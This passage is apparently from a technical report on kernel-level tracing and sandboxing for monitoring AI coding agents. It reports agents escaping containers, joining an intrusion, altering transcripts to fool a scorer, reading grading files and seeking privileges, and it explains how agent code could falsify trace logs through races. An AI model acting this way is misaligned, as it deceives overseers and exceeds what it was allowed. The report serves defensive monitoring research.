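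| Record loss | Accidental, when the tracer can't keep up | Accidental, and intent could make it worse† | Accidental, and intent could make it worse† | A count of lost records or a missing test event, if anyone checks |
| Attribution | Difficult when work is delayed or passes through another process | Equally difficult, and the investigator must also find the hostile text | Equally difficult, and the trace can't show the aim | The event appears without the instruction behind it |

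The agent's intent matters most for races. The other weaknesses affect ordinary work, so an investigator has to deal with them even when nobody suspects the agent of wrongdoing.

### Why races matter least for a mistaken agent

An argument race requires a program to change a file name during a system call, which ordinary scripts seldom do. But software builds and tests start many short processes, which can overload a tracer and make it hard to tell which instruction caused which event. If coding agents mostly run scripts, builds and tests, then lost records, indirect effects and unclear attribution should matter more than races.

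#### What coding agents run

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured Claude Code on 144 software tasks, using two models. Tests took 73.3% of the time spent on shell commands with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 44.5% with GLM-4.7-Flash. Installing packages took about 10%, and short pieces of Python took 27.0% with GLM.

*AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) compared ten agent frameworks (software that connects a model to its tools) on the same 11 coding tasks. The file-search and display programs grep, cat and find accounted for about two thirds of tool calls in SWE-agent, while Python accounted for 55% in Smolagents.

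These programs are unlikely to cause argument races by accident. The standard versions of grep, cat and find run in a single thread. Python programs can use several threads, but Python strings are immutable, so one thread of an ordinary script can't overwrite a file name that another has passed to the kernel. A parallel build usually runs as separate processes, each with its own memory.

The evidence has gaps, however. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on five benchmarks and found make, gcc and g++ among its commands, so agents do build native programs (programs compiled to run directly on the processor). The paper groups these with other less common commands, so it doesn't show how often they ran. Command names also don't show everything that ran, because a test command may run any code in the project. One task in *AgentCgroup* came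 from numba, which compiles Python functions to machine code and can run them on several threads.

Every project that Zheng and colleagues name is a Python project. An agent repairing a C++ database would run more native, multithreaded code. It is reasonable to expect few accidental argument races in the work these three studies measured, but none of them counted races, so this expectation is an inference from how the programs work.

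#### Short processes and record loss

The number of processes varies widely with the framework. Hong found that, on the same tasks, MetaGPT started a median of 117.2 programs per tool call, SWE-agent 51.6 and CAMEL 3.0. Many of the programs finish almost immediately (the median grep command took 2.9 milliseconds), so Hong used kernel tracing to catch those that periodic measurements would miss.

A kernel tracer might also lose records if an agent generates them too quickly. SWE-agent started the most processes, with a median of 724.5 per run, or about one every two seconds. If the tracer logged 1,000 calls from each process, it would produce about 500 records a second on average, far below the roughly 21,000 a second that auditd may have managed in Sekar and colleagues' file benchmark.

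Agents spend much of their time waiting for the model, so records arrive in bursts at rates above the average. If SWE-agent started all its processes in a quarter of the running time, the rate during that quarter would be about 2,000 records a second, which is only a tenth of auditd's estimated capacity. A shorter burst could still fill auditd's queue and delay the program.

Zheng and colleagues estimate that a shared server with 128 GB of memory could hold 32 to 64 agents if each reserved enough for its peak use. Sixty-four agents working at SWE-agent's average rate would produce 32,000 records a second under the same assumption, more than auditd's estimated capacity. The premise about record loss therefore looks much stronger for a crowded server than for one agent on its own machine, where it looks weak. A parallel build could also produce far more records than these coding tasks did.

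Bühler and colleagues ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex with auditd and found no significant slowdown, which fits the single-agent estimate. However, they left out most calls on files that were already open, and the agents' running times varied so much that ten runs per condition could reveal only a large effect. They also did not measure record loss.

Lost records are harder to replace when an agent wrote the code. If a conventional program misbehaves, an engineer can often run it again with a better tracer. When Zheng and colleagues gave an agent the same task three times, the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced entirely different solutions. Unless someone had saved the agent's code, repeating the request would probably not reproduce the events that the tracer missed.

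#### Retries, failures and attribution

Agents often rerun the same command. Zheng and colleagues found sequences of at least three consecutive shell calls with the same test command in 85% of tasks with Haiku and 97% with GLM, and the longest sequence had 56 retries. Each attempt may follow a different edit, so an investigator needs to know which attempt produced a particular file. Identical command text can't be used to tell the attempts apart, and timing becomes less reliable when attempts fail quickly.

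On one software benchmark, Yuan and colleagues found that 30.7 to 39.8% of the shell commands issued by Google's Gemma model failed. A failed command may still have changed some files before it stopped, so an investigator needs the result of each operation it attempted as well as its final status.

There is therefore a strong case for ranking races last when the goal is to find out what a mistaken agent did during ordinary development. Retries, scripts and delayed jobs are a normal part of that work, and they make events harder to attribute even if the tracer records every one correctly.

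### Why evidence has to allow for the worst case

A log's average error rate matters less when the log is used as evidence about one particular run. Suppose a company discovers that customer data has leaked, and its log shows an agent opening only harmless files that day. The company might conclude that the agent had nothing to do with the leak. But if the agent's code could have caused false entries, the log can't establish this, because trusting the log means assuming that the code didn't cause any.

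The skill needed for deliberate interference is also less of a barrier than it once was. Demonstrating races against system-call wrappers took a specialist when Watson did it in 2007, but coding agents can now write native, multithreaded programs with little effort. In the Hugging Face break-in described below, agents found a way to run their own code on another company's servers, so it would be unwise to assume that the strongest models can't do technically difficult security work.

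The model's ability may not matter at all when an agent has been redirected, because the agent only needs to run the attacker's script. Bühler and colleagues point out that people distribute skills through public marketplaces, much as they distribute software packages. An attacker could put the effort into one malicious skill and reach every agent that loads it.

A log has to meet a higher standard when someone uses it to rule something out, even if false entries are rare. An engineer looking for the command that broke a build can accept a small chance of a false file name, and can check the file afterwards. An investigator who says that an agent never opened a confidential file needs a tracer that would have recorded the access even if the code had been hostile.

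### Evidence on agents' conduct

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of agents interfering with records. It describes how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

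The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software vulnerabilities, and many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored.

The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and many therefore became interested in changing them. Of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators reviewed, at least 96 contained tool calls that didn't match what the agent had run. All the examples they found were small tests. When agents gave a reason for altering transcripts, it was to mislead the scorer, not a person. The investigators couldn't rule out subtler changes, partly because they had to rely on AI agents to analyse so much material.

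These numbers don't show how often agents in general alter records. OpenAI had selected the transcripts because the agents had used the message board or shown signs of taking part in the intrusion, and many of those agents were trying to pass impossible tasks. The records were transcripts produced by the agent software, not kernel traces. A separate kernel trace might have shown the commands that really ran. But some agents had broken out of their containers, so a tracer on the same machine might not have been safe either.

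Models have also broken rules under less unusual conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating, which it defines as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules, in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested attempted to cheat at least sometimes. When asked about their actions, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often left it out of their written reasoning. An agent's own account is therefore a poor substitute for an independent record.

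AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the way developers train a model has a substantial effect. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded the task's limits and used some form of deception. METR collected only known incidents, so the list can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

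Agents that cheat often leave evidence in ordinary records of their activity. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the tests. In six of them, the kernel's records of file access showed that the agent had read the files used to grade its work. In two, the agent had run the benchmark's own solution instead of working out an answer. Neither kind of cheating was visible from the passing grades. These examples don't show how many agents avoid detection, since a monitor can only find what it records.

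Nobody appears to have published data on how often AI agents try to evade kernel tracing, or how often they succeed. The evidence on cheating is a good reason not to assume that every agent will cooperate with its monitor, but it doesn't show how likely a particular kernel log is to be false.

### Reducing the dependence on intent

An operator can choose a design that stays reliable whether the agent is mistaken, redirected or pursuing its own aim. Much of that reliability comes from recording at LSM hooks, confining the agent from outside, and sending the records to another machine.

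#### Recording at LSM hooks

A tracer that reads the kernel's own copy of a file name at an LSM hook has the same protection from argument races no matter who wrote the program, so the operator doesn't have to predict whether the agent will write threaded code.

The agent must not be able to turn the tracer off. Houssel and colleagues note that, by default, only privileged users can load eBPF programs, so an agent running under an ordinary account can't normally change the tracer. This protection fails if the agent gains control of the kernel. Cui and colleagues also assume a trusted kernel for Agent-Warden, which treats the agent software as untrusted. This assumption needs care because AISI found that some models tried to gain extra privileges on the system they were running on.

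Tracing only the agent's container through its cgroup requires Linux 6.0 or later. According to Houssel and colleagues, only two older versions, 5.10 and 5.15, still receive long-term support, and that support ends in December 2026. Old kernels should therefore become a less common obstacle.

Cgroups could also help with attribution. Zheng and colleagues built a system that gives each tool call its own cgroup to control memory and processor use. If a tracer recorded the cgroup with every event, an investigator could tell 56 identical test commands apart without relying on timing. That use is an inference from a design intended for managing resources. This method would miss a job that cron started later, because cron runs outside the tool call's cgroup.

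#### Confinement in current coding agents

Bühler and colleagues describe similar limits in two widely used coding agents. Codex in its default mode and Claude Code in its manual mode let commands write inside the project's workspace but restrict network access and writes elsewhere.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands uses Apple's Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Bubblewrap is a program that isolates the file system without administrator privileges. Anthropic says every process that a command starts inherits the same limits, so a restriction on a Python script also applies to any program the script launches. Network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy allows connections only to approved domains and prompts the user about new ones.

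Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both network and file-system isolation. Without network limits, a redirected agent could send private keys to an attacker. Even with those limits, it could regain network access by changing files outside the sandbox, unless its file-system access is also limited.

The protection covers the shell commands that Claude Code runs, but not its built-in tools, hooks (commands that run at set points in a session) or MCP servers (separate programs that give the agent extra tools). To put all of these behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in its sandbox runtime or in a container. Anthropic says that an optional seccomp filter on Linux also blocks Unix domain sockets. This should close one of the indirect paths through background services.

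Confinement also limits what a program can do undetected by falsifying log entries, because winning a race against a passive tracer gives it no extra permissions. If the sandbox prevented writes outside the workspace, the program could not have changed the system's password file, even if the log contains a wrong file name. Similarly, a wrong network address in the log can't mean a direct connection to an unknown server if the proxy allowed connections only to a package registry. An investigator can therefore rule out some events without trusting the log, but needs a record of the sandbox's settings at the time, including any exceptions the user approved.

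Blocking an action can make the trace less informative about an attack. Bühler and colleagues explain that when a sandbox stops the first forbidden step, the steps that depend on it never happen. The log shows a refused operation but not what the attacker would have done next. Blocking is right on a computer with real data, but to study a suspicious skill, they let the attack run to completion in an isolated virtual machine.

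#### Records kept on another machine

An agent that gains control of its own machine can't change records that another machine has already received, unless it also breaks into that machine. The Hugging Face investigation gives some support for keeping the authoritative copy out of the agent's reach. Some agents found that they could edit or delete log files inside their containers, but correctly concluded that these weren't the authoritative copy. A few still tried to tamper with the logs. Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent had removed earlier entries from its transcript, but they couldn't rule it out.

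Records are also at risk for as long as they stay on the machine where the agent runs. Bühler and colleagues' monitor records the agent inside a virtual machine and copies the results out when the run ends. That suits a short experiment, but an agent that took over the virtual machine during the run might tamper with the records before they are copied. Slack's system streams records continuously to a separate server, which leaves fewer of them exposed. Streaming does not correct what the tracer recorded, so the server would still receive any false file names.

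#### Harm within the agent's permissions

These measures help least when the agent has permission to take the harmful action. Bühler and colleagues' monitor detected 14 of the 18 attacks the agent carried out, and raised no alerts in 25 runs without the malicious instruction. The four it missed were the changes to a repository's settings described earlier, which did not rely on a race or a hidden system call. Detecting them would take a rule specific to the task, because adding a new repository address is normal in some projects and suspicious in others.
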